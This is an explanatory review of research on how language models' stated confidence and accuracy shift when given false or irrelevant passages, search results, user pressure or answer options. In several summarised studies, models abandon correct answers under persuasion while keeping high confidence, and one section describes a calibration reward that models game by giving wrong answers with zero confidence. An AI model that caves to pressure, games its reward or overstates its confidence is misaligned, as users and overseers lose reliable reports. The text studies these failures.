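### Confidence that should have fallen, and confidence that should have stayed put

When Liu and colleagues added false passages, the models' mean confidence hardly changed. For a model that is overconfident throughout, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so if confidence stayed the same, the rise in ECE implies that accuracy fell by roughly 32 points for Llama and 35 for R1-Llama.

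Wrong answers are partly excusable here, because there are two false passages and only one true one. On open questions the false passages can name different wrong answers, but on yes-or-no questions they have to agree. The effect shows on StrategyQA, a yes-or-no dataset, where Llama had its lowest ECE of the four datasets with the true passage alone (0.046) and its highest with the false passages added (0.648). AUROC fell as low as 0.290, meaning that wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. A reader who knew nothing about the subject might also side with the two false passages, but ought to be less sure than someone who had read only one passage, because the passages disagree.

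Mean confidence rose in both models when irrelevant passages were added, although there was no reason for it to change, since the good passage was still there and nothing contradicted it. The increase in ECE was modest, and for R1-Llama so small that it may be noise. The fall in AUROC matters more because it means that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Liu and colleagues think that the models become unduly confident simply because there is more text. Their test can't confirm this, since it doesn't vary the amount of text separately from its content.

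The models' confidence lacked sensitivity when passages were false and robustness when they were irrelevant. A single correction will not fix both problems. For example, subtracting 0.3 from every confidence would lower ECE on the inputs with false passages, but it would make the model underconfident when it has only the good passage, and it would leave AUROC unchanged.

In the study's appendix, the prompt for writing the irrelevant passages asks for passages that *support* the right answer. If Gemini had followed that prompt, higher confidence would have been sensible. The prompt is probably a misprint, because a sample response elsewhere in the paper describes an irrelevant passage about making sourdough bread, next to a question about the Paris climate agreement. Anyone repeating the experiment should still check the actual passages.

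Liu and colleagues also tested Llama without any good passages. With only false passages, average ECE was 0.777, so the model was almost certainly right no more than about 22% of the time. With only irrelevant passages, ECE was 0.273 and AUROC was 0.738, higher than with the good passage alone. Llama had to answer from memory in that case, and its confidence seems to have partly reflected which answers it knew.

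### Three rules for handling bad passages

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should behave. Here, f(q, P) is the model's answer to question q and its confidence when given passages P, and f(q, ∅) is its answer and confidence with no passages.

| Rule | When it applies | Ideal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict independence | Some passages are false | f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅) |
| Noise invariance | Some passages are irrelevant | f(q, P) ≈ f(q, P without the irrelevant passages) |
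| Parametric fallback | No passage supports the right answer | f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅) |

("Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training.)

A model can't apply these rules directly, because nothing in the input marks which passages are false. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use instead relies on whether a passage offers an answer, which the model can check. The model labels a passage "highly relevant" if it offers an answer, right or wrong. If only one passage offers an answer, or if several offer answers that agree, the model should answer from the passages. If the answers contradict each other, or if no passage offers one, it should use its own knowledge instead of the passages.

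The two versions of conflict independence require different answers when no other passage offers a competing answer to a false one. Suppose the search for the longest river in France returns the library's opening hours, some tourist advice about Paris, and the false passage about the Seine. Under the prompt, the model should say "Seine", because only that passage offers an answer. Under the formal version, it should ignore the passage and say "Loire" if it knows that. The prompt would also lead the model to accept two false passages that agree with each other. The training examples don't cover false passages without competition either, since every false passage in them appears alongside the good one.

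### Training on about 2,000 filtered answers

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on its own answers. The counts below are for Llama.

1. They took questions from the HotpotQA training set and gave each one three passages. Some sets contained the good passage and at least one false one, some contained the good passage with related or irrelevant ones, and some contained no good passage.
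2. The model produced 16 responses to each input, 96,000 in all. Each response was supposed to classify the passages, apply the rules, and end with an answer and a confidence.
3. A program discarded responses in which it could not find all the parts, which left 78,200.
4. It discarded responses that misjudged the passages. This removed more than half and left 35,255.
5. It kept only responses that visibly applied the rules, which left 28,790. The check looks for expressions such as "rules" and "Step 4", so it can't tell whether the model applied them properly.
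6. For each input it kept the response with the lowest Brier score, which left 4,895.
7. It kept only questions for which all four models still had a response, and then evened out the three kinds of passage set. This left 1,945 examples per model.

Selecting responses by Brier score is a little strange because, for a single response, the score is lowest when a right answer has a confidence near 100% or a wrong one has a confidence near 0%. If a model gets a question right in 4 of 16 attempts, its confidence should be about 25%, but the filter may well keep a right answer with 95% confidence. The model therefore learns extreme confidence levels from the selected examples. These extremes may balance out when averaged over many similar questions, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

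### How much the training helped

The main test again used three passages per question, in various combinations of good, false, related and irrelevant passages. These are the average ECEs over the four datasets.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt, no training | Trained on answers and confidences only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 |
| Qwen | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
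| R1-Llama | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| R1-Qwen | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.296 |

Liu and colleagues describe the gain as 10.9% in-domain. The averages show that this means points, from 0.405 to 0.296, which is a relative reduction of 27%. The out-of-domain gain of 8.0% is also in points, from 0.277 to 0.198, or 29% in relative terms. (The paper uses the percent sign for both. With passages from Contriever it gives the same improvement once as 19.1% and once as 39.0%.)

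The "out-of-domain" test is also a smaller change than its name suggests. The models got five passages instead of three, on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. The training questions all came from HotpotQA, so three of the four datasets in the "in-domain" test were already new to the models. The results with real search engines are better evidence that the training generalises. The gains were larger there, at 14.6 points with keyword search and 19.1 with Contriever.

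Training on the answers and confidences alone, without the reasoning about passages, produced no average improvement. It helped Llama and Qwen by about 5 points each but made the two DeepSeek models worse, possibly because they had learned to reason at length before answering and these examples contained no reasoning. The confidence numbers in the training data do not explain the improvement by themselves.

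Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, produced about half of the improvement in ECE. The prompt made models less confident overall, but it slightly reduced how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (average AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.638). The full training raised average AUROC to 0.730.

In a comparison in the appendix, agreement among repeated samples, which requires no training, was better calibrated on average than the trained models' stated confidence. For the two DeepSeek models, measuring how often the samples gave the same answer produced ECEs of 0.190 and 0.170, compared with 0.311 and 0.344 for stated confidence after training. The difference was smaller across all four models, with average ECEs of 0.279 for sample agreement and 0.296 for training. The trained models do have better AUROC, and they need only one response per question, which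 matters when every response costs money.

To find the source of the gain, Liu and colleagues used the trained model's responses for one group of questions at a time and kept the original responses for the rest.

| Passages offering an answer | Fall in ECE, Qwen | Fall in ECE, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| Exactly one | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| None | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| All questions swapped | 0.102 | 0.145 |

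Both models gained least when exactly one passage offered an answer, the case where the rules prescribe the obvious response. Llama gained most when several passages offered answers, and Qwen when none did. The separate reductions in ECE don't add up to the total because ECE pools all the answers before measuring the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Swapping in the new responses doesn't establish that any single rule caused its share of the gain, since those responses all came from a model trained on all three rules.

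Accuracy rose by between 1.15 and 1.67 points in three of the models and fell by about 5% in Llama. One of the paper's examples shows how calibration can improve without the answer getting better. The question is about the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. One passage correctly names Rigel VII, and two false ones name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The original Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. The trained Llama detected the contradiction, fell back on its own knowledge as instructed, and answered "Xenon Prime", a planet that none of the passages mentions, with 10% confidence. The squared error dropped from 0.64 to 0.01. The lower confidence is useful to software that discards doubtful answers, but a user would still not have the correct name of the planet.

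### When the model's own knowledge is out of date

Falling back on a model's own knowledge works best when that knowledge is accurate. For example, a model may have learned in training that Anna Berg is the mayor of a town, but she has since lost an election to Tom Lind. A search returns a recent news report that names Lind and an old profile that names Berg.

The two passages contradict each other, so under the rule the model ignores both. It answers "Anna Berg", and because her name appeared often in its training data, it might be 95% confident without any passages. The rule therefore leads to a confident mistake, even though the date on the news report would have settled the question. People build retrieval systems for questions like this, and Liu and colleagues give changing facts as a reason to put retrieved text ahead of a model's memory.

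They concede that contradictory passages may contain the right answer and that a model's knowledge may be stale. They defend the rule as a cautious fallback, meant to prevent overconfidence rather than to find the right answer in every conflict. But the formal rule requires the confidence that the model would have had without passages, which need not be cautious. In their own comparison, the untrained models were *worse* calibrated without passages than with them. The low confidence in the *Simpsons* example must come from the training on confidence, or from Llama not knowing the answer. Berg's case is different because the model is confident in its own answer.

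Liu and colleagues' tests were unlikely to expose this problem because the four datasets appeared between 2018 and 2023, before any of the models, so few of the questions concern facts that changed after training. They leave conflicts caused by facts changing over time to future work. It would be safer for a model to lower its confidence whenever passages disagree, regardless of what it learned in training, and to check for dates and sources before ignoring any passage.

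### Search tools raise confidence in wrong answers

Some models decide for themselves when to search instead of being given a fixed set of passages. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use the tool well. They compared its stated confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the differences.

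| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Running code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Running code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the increase to noise in search results. They add that a faulty program often crashes, whereas a search nearly always returns something, so the model gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

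The second explanation fits the numbers better than the first. Xuan and colleagues never varied how noisy the search results were, so their experiment can't separate the effect of bad passages from the effect of searching. Noisier search also doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. With a local copy of Wikipedia, the search-trained model answered 35% of a set of short factual questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, which Xuan and colleagues regard as noisier, it answered 76% correctly. At that accuracy, a model that is overconfident throughout can't have an ECE above 0.24.

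Xuan and colleagues also tried to train the overconfidence away, and one of their attempts shows how this can go wrong. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. They started from an existing reward:

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

Under this reward, a right answer with zero confidence scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore avoid a negative score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. With this reward, the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. A second reward, which gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, resulted in an ECE of 0.303 and an accuracy of 45.5%.

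### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence on larger models is about accuracy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven datasets and tested seven reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. They report that Gemini's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with unrelated chat histories and 38.3% with distractors written to resemble the question. Their average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary mean, the 38.3% fall becomes 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0. This fall varied widely by task. Gemini dropped from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that combine several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

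Lee and colleagues also studied uncertainty and found the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had found. They added zero to ten distractors resembling the question and measured the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors, and they interpreted this as lower confidence.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. A model can be less certain about which words to produce and still state 90% confidence at the end. The entropy result may also be partly an artefact of response length. The score uses only the ten most uncertain tokens in a response, and a longer response has more chances to contain very uncertain ones. Lee and colleagues found that distractors resembling the question make models reason for longer. They did not report whether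 the extra uncertainty matched the loss of accuracy, so we can't tell from their test whether the models were still overconfident. They also don't name the model behind the entropy measurements in the main text.

A short search found no 2026 study that measures the calibration of a current frontier model with irrelevant or false passages in its input.

The closest test of a recent commercial model uses a different task. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lists of 100 probabilities and asked them to summarize each list with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Each list came with one of six stories, about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. Calibration here means that higher probabilities get phrases that express greater likelihood,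 and it doesn't depend on whether the model's own answers are right.

The story changed the calibration scores of most of the models, although it should make no difference because the numbers mean the same thing in every story. No story consistently helped or hurt, and sorting the stories by how much was at stake revealed no pattern either. Telling the models the most likely value, instead of having them work it out from the list, made the scores vary less between stories but didn't raise them. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation may be deliberate caution, since a model might reasonably avoid saying "virtually certain" to someone asking about cancer.

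GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected by the story and scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing how likely an event was. The other eight models, most of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored 0.78 or less. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for describing how *uncertain* the estimate was. It mostly chose phrases that expressed moderate uncertainty, whether the 100 probabilities were close together or far apart.

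## What happens to confidence when the input suggests a wrong answer?

Suppose a model answers "Loire" with 0.90 confidence, and the user replies that they are fairly sure it's the Seine. The model can keep its answer or switch, and in either case its confidence can stay high or drop.

| Answer afterwards | Confidence afterwards | What the confidence tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Still "Loire" | High | No warning, and none needed |
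| Still "Loire" | Low | A warning about a right answer |
| Now "Seine" | Low | A warning about a wrong answer |
| Now "Seine" | High | No warning about a wrong answer |

The final confidence alone doesn't show a user whether the model kept or changed its answer. A user who remembers the first answer can see that it changed, but not which answer is right. If the suggestion was in the first message, there is no earlier answer to compare.

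When a model changes its answer, it also matters which answer the confidence refers to. If the Loire and the Seine are the only options and the model's confidence in the Loire falls from 0.90 to 0.10, its confidence in the Seine rises from 0.10 to 0.90. The model's confidence in its chosen answer can therefore stay the same despite a large change in its probabilities.

### Perfect agreement that did not last

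In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that a model seemed to answer correctly with complete confidence. They took questions from three public datasets and asked Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 2025 open model from Alibaba, each one 30 times. They kept the 995 questions that it answered correctly every time. On these questions, confidence measured by agreement among samples is 1.0 and accuracy is 100%, so the calibration error is 0.

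They then placed a made-up discussion before each question, in which other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. For example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it named Jacob Palis after the other systems did. Accuracy on the 995 questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. If the original confidence of 1.0 were kept, the calibration error would be 0.662.

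Selection explains little of this fall. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of producing 30 right answers in a row, so the test may have included a few facts the model knew less reliably, but nowhere near two thirds. The size of the fall depends on the setup. In a later test where all the peers gave the same wrong answer, the same model still scored 62% on its more fragile facts and 81% on its sturdier ones. Xu and colleagues don't explain why accuracy fell so much further in the first test, and 33.8% should not be taken as a typical rate.

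They also report only answers and refusals, so we don't know how confident the model was in its new, wrong answers.

### Why repeated sampling misses the weakness

When a model answers the same question thirty times, its answers differ only because of random word sampling. They can be used to estimate how likely the model is to give an answer when nobody contradicts it, but that probability does not determine how likely it is to give the same answer after a wrong suggestion.

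Suppose we measure a model's confidence in two facts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. Suggesting the wrong answer lowers the log-odds for both facts by 8.

| | Log-odds alone | Chance of a right answer | Log-odds after the suggestion | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 5 | 0.993 | −3 | 0.047 |
| Fact B | 12 | 0.99999 | 4 | 0.982 |

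The model gets all 30 samples right about 82% of the time for fact A and almost always for fact B. Both facts therefore usually get a confidence of 1.0, even though the suggestion sharply lowers accuracy on fact A and barely changes it on fact B. Many more samples would eventually reveal the difference between them, but a suggestion may also affect some facts more strongly than others, and sampling without a suggestion can't measure that, however many samples are taken.

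Sampling again after the suggestion doesn't reveal the weakness either. If the model now answers "Seine" 30 times out of 30, agreement is perfect again. Only comparing the answers from before and after the suggestion reveals the weakness, which is why methods such as *CaliDist* deliberately put wrong suggestions in the prompt.

### Testing a fact through its neighbours

Xu and colleagues try to predict which facts a model will stick to when the input suggests a wrong answer, without testing it on such input. They propose that a model is more likely to stick to a fact if it also knows related facts. They used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to generate related questions for each of 2,000 facts. After three experts checked the questions, almost eight per fact remained. Some are yes-or-no questions about the correct answer or about something that follows from it. Others ask the model to use a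 different attribute to pick the correct answer from similar candidates.

If p₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m related questions, the neighbour-consistency score is

$$S=p_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

With p₀ = 1 and related shares of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.324 and its fourth root is 0.75, so the score is 0.75. The root keeps the score from shrinking merely because a fact has more neighbours. But if the model always gets one related question wrong, the score is 0 regardless of the others.

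In one case, a model was asked which queen co-founded a hospital in Hawaii in 1859. It correctly named Queen Emma in every sample, but answered "no" when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. When the input included the true but unhelpful statement that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Queen Victoria instead.

For the main test, Xu and colleagues used only facts with perfect agreement. They compared accuracy after interference from simulated peers between the 35% of these facts with the highest neighbour scores and the 35% with the lowest.

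| Model | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct version | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

The score contains information that agreement lacks, since agreement was perfect in both groups, but it is a fairly weak predictor. For the instruct version of Qwen3, if we count each fact as either surviving or not, whether a fact is in the high or low group predicts its survival with an AUROC of only about 0.58. The difference for that model is larger at the extremes, with 87.7% for the top 5% and 49.0% for the bottom 5%, but each of those groups has only 36 facts.

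High-scoring facts were also better known and easier. Xu and colleagues don't compare facts of equal popularity, so the score may partly measure how well known a fact is. The gap did not clearly narrow as model size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made results worse, while asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn helped in nearly every setting.

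### Training a model to keep its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts sturdier. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong, taught it the answers through paraphrased questions, and made two copies of the result. The frozen copy, the teacher, saw each question alone. The student saw the same question after a passage, either about related facts or ordinary web text. Training adjusted the student so that its probabilities for possible answers y to question x, given the passage c, came close to the teacher's probabilities without the passage:

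$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(y\mid c,x)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is 0 when the two distributions are the same, so the method trains both the model's answer and its token-probability confidence to be robust.

| Training | Accuracy with no added text | With simulated peers | With claims from named sources |
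|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions with background facts | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Matching the teacher | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of interference was 27 points higher than with the better of the other methods. This is a large gain, but the student still lost about a third of its accuracy, and the experiment covered only 100 facts.

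The training doesn't confirm the theory about neighbouring facts, because it rewards the model for ignoring passages and could work without any wider knowledge. Because none of those passages gives a good reason to change the answer, a model trained this way might also resist true corrections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger but don't test it.

### Four rounds of pressure from a user

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) recorded the model's stated confidence with each answer. From 1,500 factual questions, they kept those the model answered correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase. A simulated user then argued for a plausible false answer over up to four turns of the same conversation. The user first said the model was wrong and gave the false answer, then claimed to be certain, then insisted, and finally cited a trusted reference.

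Dutta and colleagues define collapse as the first turn in which the model explicitly adopts the suggested false answer, so refusals and other mistakes don't count. They saved the conversation at that point and ran several separate tests from it. In one, they asked the question again in the same conversation and told the model to set the user's claims aside. In the others, they asked it in a new conversation, as multiple choice, after three unrelated exchanges, or in new words after five unrelated exchanges.

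The main results cover eight small open models, run in compressed form. The last two columns include only questions on which the model had collapsed.

| Model | Usable questions | Collapse | Right again, same conversation | Right again, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
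| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 22 | 90.9% | 45.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

After the pressure, most models could still give the right answer in a new conversation. Llama 3.2 3B and the 7B DeepSeek model collapsed about equally often but behaved differently afterwards. Part of this difference may come from the wording, since the retests phrased the question differently. In a stricter comparison with identical wording, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole argument in its input, and 42 of 46 when its input had only the question and a neutral acknowledgment before the request. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant.

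Larger open models collapsed far less often on a separate set of 300 questions. Their rates ranged from 4.0% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 21.6% for Qwen 3.8 27B, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at 8.0%. The wording of the challenge also affected how often models collapsed. In the three small models tested, twelve single challenges written by two people, some of them quite polite, caused collapse 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average than the standard contradiction.

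The paper's appendix reports confidence results for Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Under pressure, these models gave 124 false answers, 123 of them with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Those 123 answers match the last row of the opening table. Rejecting answers with a stated confidence below 0.8 would have stopped only one of the 124. Because these answers were selected for being wrong, they don't measure calibration in general.

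Dutta and colleagues also measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the right answer over the false ones, as a difference in log-probability per token. For Llama 3.2 3B, this margin was 3.70 before the pressure, −4.16 at collapse, 1.07 when they asked again in the same conversation, and 3.50 in a new one. Because the model's probabilities favoured the false answer at collapse, token-probability confidence would probably not have helped much in detecting the error either.

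### Too sure of its own answer, too easily swayed by criticism

Suggestions do change a model's confidence, but often by the wrong amount. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then told it what a fictitious second language model had answered, and how accurate that model supposedly was, from 50% to 100%. The second model's answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. Gemma's first answer was either visible or hidden when it made its final choice.

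They calculated confidence from token probabilities, after temperature scaling had brought the ECE to 0.09. They followed Gemma's confidence in its *first* answer even when it switched, and compared it with what Bayes' rule prescribes. If Gemma starts at 0.8 and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence in the first answer should become

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=0.63.$$

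So the model's confidence should fall, but its answer should stay the same. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was, on average, above or below the Bayesian value.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident without any new evidence. This increase disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, so merely seeing an answer didn't cause it. Disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows after disagreement, and 1.10 times as far after agreement. Gemma changed its answer after disagreement in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden, and in 39.2% when it was visible.

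The +0.09 in the bottom right cell is modest because two errors partly cancel. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, but after correcting for this boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave disagreement twice the proper weight.

They call the −0.30 underconfidence, but with only two options it also means that Gemma was overconfident by 0.30 in the adviser's answer. A user who sees only Gemma's final answer after a switch would see the overconfidence.

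Gemma's initial confidence did predict how easily it would switch. When a disagreeing adviser had 50% accuracy, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.77 and usually kept its answer if it was higher. The threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70%. This is compatible with the failure of perfect agreement in the work by Xu and colleagues, where every fact had a confidence of 1.0, so confidence could not distinguish between the facts.

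GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B also gave disagreement too much weight. OpenAI's o1-preview tended to stick with a visible answer too, but its token probabilities were not available. The adviser disagreed with both right and wrong first answers, so its advice was sometimes correct. The experiment therefore measures the response to disagreement in general, not just to false suggestions.

### Calibration scores after persuasion

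*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that persuasive follow-up messages made the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much worse, and that confidence and correctness could move in opposite directions. *Not One Belief* (2026), summarising earlier research on persuasion, notes that a model can assign a higher probability to its whole answer when it switches to a wrong one.

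Training a model to agree with wrong answers doesn't necessarily worsen its calibration score. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for giving planted wrong answers and then tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The model's ECE rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the data don't support the "collapse" in the title. The result doesn't show that such training is harmless, because a calibration score doesn't measure how easily a model is swayed.

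### Newer models, and suggestions that are right

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user, was common in earlier models. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a plain statement of opinion led models to accept a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

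In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and to the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In one comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so even if Sonnet 5 adopted every correct one, it must also have adopted 56% of the wrong ones.

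These results concern answers, so they don't tell us whether the models' confidence fell when they gave way.

The models followed false claims from an expert or a lookup tool far more often than they followed a user's opinion, and they did so more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that much of this behaviour is ordinary use of new information, with too much weight given to an unsupported claim, rather than an attempt to please the user.

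A model's resistance to suggestions is hard to judge on its own. When a suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5, which seemed more resistant to users, also ignored more good advice. Instructions that reduced agreement with users also reduced agreement with reliable sources.

Dutta and colleagues tested a simple safeguard against pressure and found that it also blocked genuine corrections. Whenever a model changed its answer, they asked the question twice in new conversations and kept the result only if the two answers matched. For two small models, this removed the last 2 false answers out of 200. It also reduced the number of right answers after a genuine correction from 163 out of 200 to none, because the new conversations included neither the pressure nor the correction.

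## Why do wrong answer options sometimes make calibration look better?

In the experiments so far, wrong answers in the input mostly made models less accurate, but one study appears to show that they can help. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine language models factual questions from three datasets. Each model answered every question first without options, then with four options, one right and three plausible but wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions chosen to be hard for strong models, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 73.4% with the options, and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037.

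Chhikara calls the wrong options distractors, as exam writers do. Besides these distractors, the second prompt contains the right answer and a guarantee that it is among the options. The experiment therefore doesn't show that distractors alone improve calibration, and it doesn't test resistance to misleading context.

### The right answer is on the list

A model with no knowledge of French rivers will rarely name the Loire in response to an open-ended question. If it has to choose between the Loire, the Seine, the Rhône and the Garonne, it will be right a quarter of the time by guessing. If its confidence is 80% in both cases, adding the options lowers its ECE from about 0.80 to 0.55, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

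Similar arithmetic applies to GPT-4o. If it was overconfident throughout the open test, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.80. The table shows what its ECE would have been if every answer had kept a confidence of 0.80.

| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Accuracy | ECE with confidence fixed at 0.80 | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 35.1% | 0.449 | 0.450 |
| Options, with pure guessing on the questions it had missed | 51.3% | 0.287 | (hypothetical) |
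| Options, actual accuracy | 73.4% | 0.066 | 0.037 |

More than 90% of the improvement would have occurred even if confidence hadn't changed. The actual mean confidence with options must have been between 0.70 and 0.77, because it can't differ from the accuracy by more than the ECE. So confidence fell by at most about 0.10, while accuracy rose by 0.38. Calibration improved mainly because the options made the task easier, which brought accuracy closer to the confidence the model already had.

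GPT-4o did much better than guessing, so the options must have helped in other ways too. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options. The options may also contain clues to the right answer. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* examines models' tendency to base their choice more on the answer options than on understanding the question.

The guarantee that one of the options is correct is also real evidence, unlike a false passage. Suppose a model gives the Loire a probability of 0.40, the Seine, the Rhône and the Garonne 0.10 each, and all other rivers 0.30 together. Once it learns that the answer is one of the four, it can rule out the other rivers, and its confidence in the Loire should rise to 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57.

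Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU exam questions with "none of the above" as an option. When the right answer was missing from the list, so that "none of the above" was correct, performance dropped by 30 to 50%. In those cases the models had to reject every specific answer, which is closer to resisting a wrong suggestion. Part of the drop may come from a general reluctance to choose "none of the above", whatever the other options are.

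Relative improvements are even easier to misread. Chhikara reports gains in accuracy of up to 460%. A hypothetical model that answers 5% of the open questions correctly would get 28.75% with four options if it guessed at random on the rest, a gain of 475%. This is one reason smaller models, which start with very low accuracy, seem to benefit so much. Chhikara notes that these models remain badly calibrated even with the options, and that questions about people are a persistent weak spot.

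### The exception on easier questions

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that strong models mostly answer correctly, the options improved accuracy but made calibration slightly worse for two of the larger models. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083, and GPT-4-turbo's rose from 0.025 to 0.048.

One would expect this if the options raise accuracy more than confidence. When confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.35, higher accuracy narrows the gap. When both are 0.90, raising accuracy to 0.95 opens a gap of 0.05 and makes the model underconfident. But ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so confidence could instead have risen too far. The increases are also small enough that chance may explain part of them.

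### How many right answers the options cost

Accuracy rose overall, but some answers went from right to wrong. Chhikara calls these "harmed" and reports them as a percentage of all answers that switched between right and wrong in either direction. Dividing by the number of answers that were right to begin with would better measure how easily wrong options sway a model, since only those answers could be harmed.

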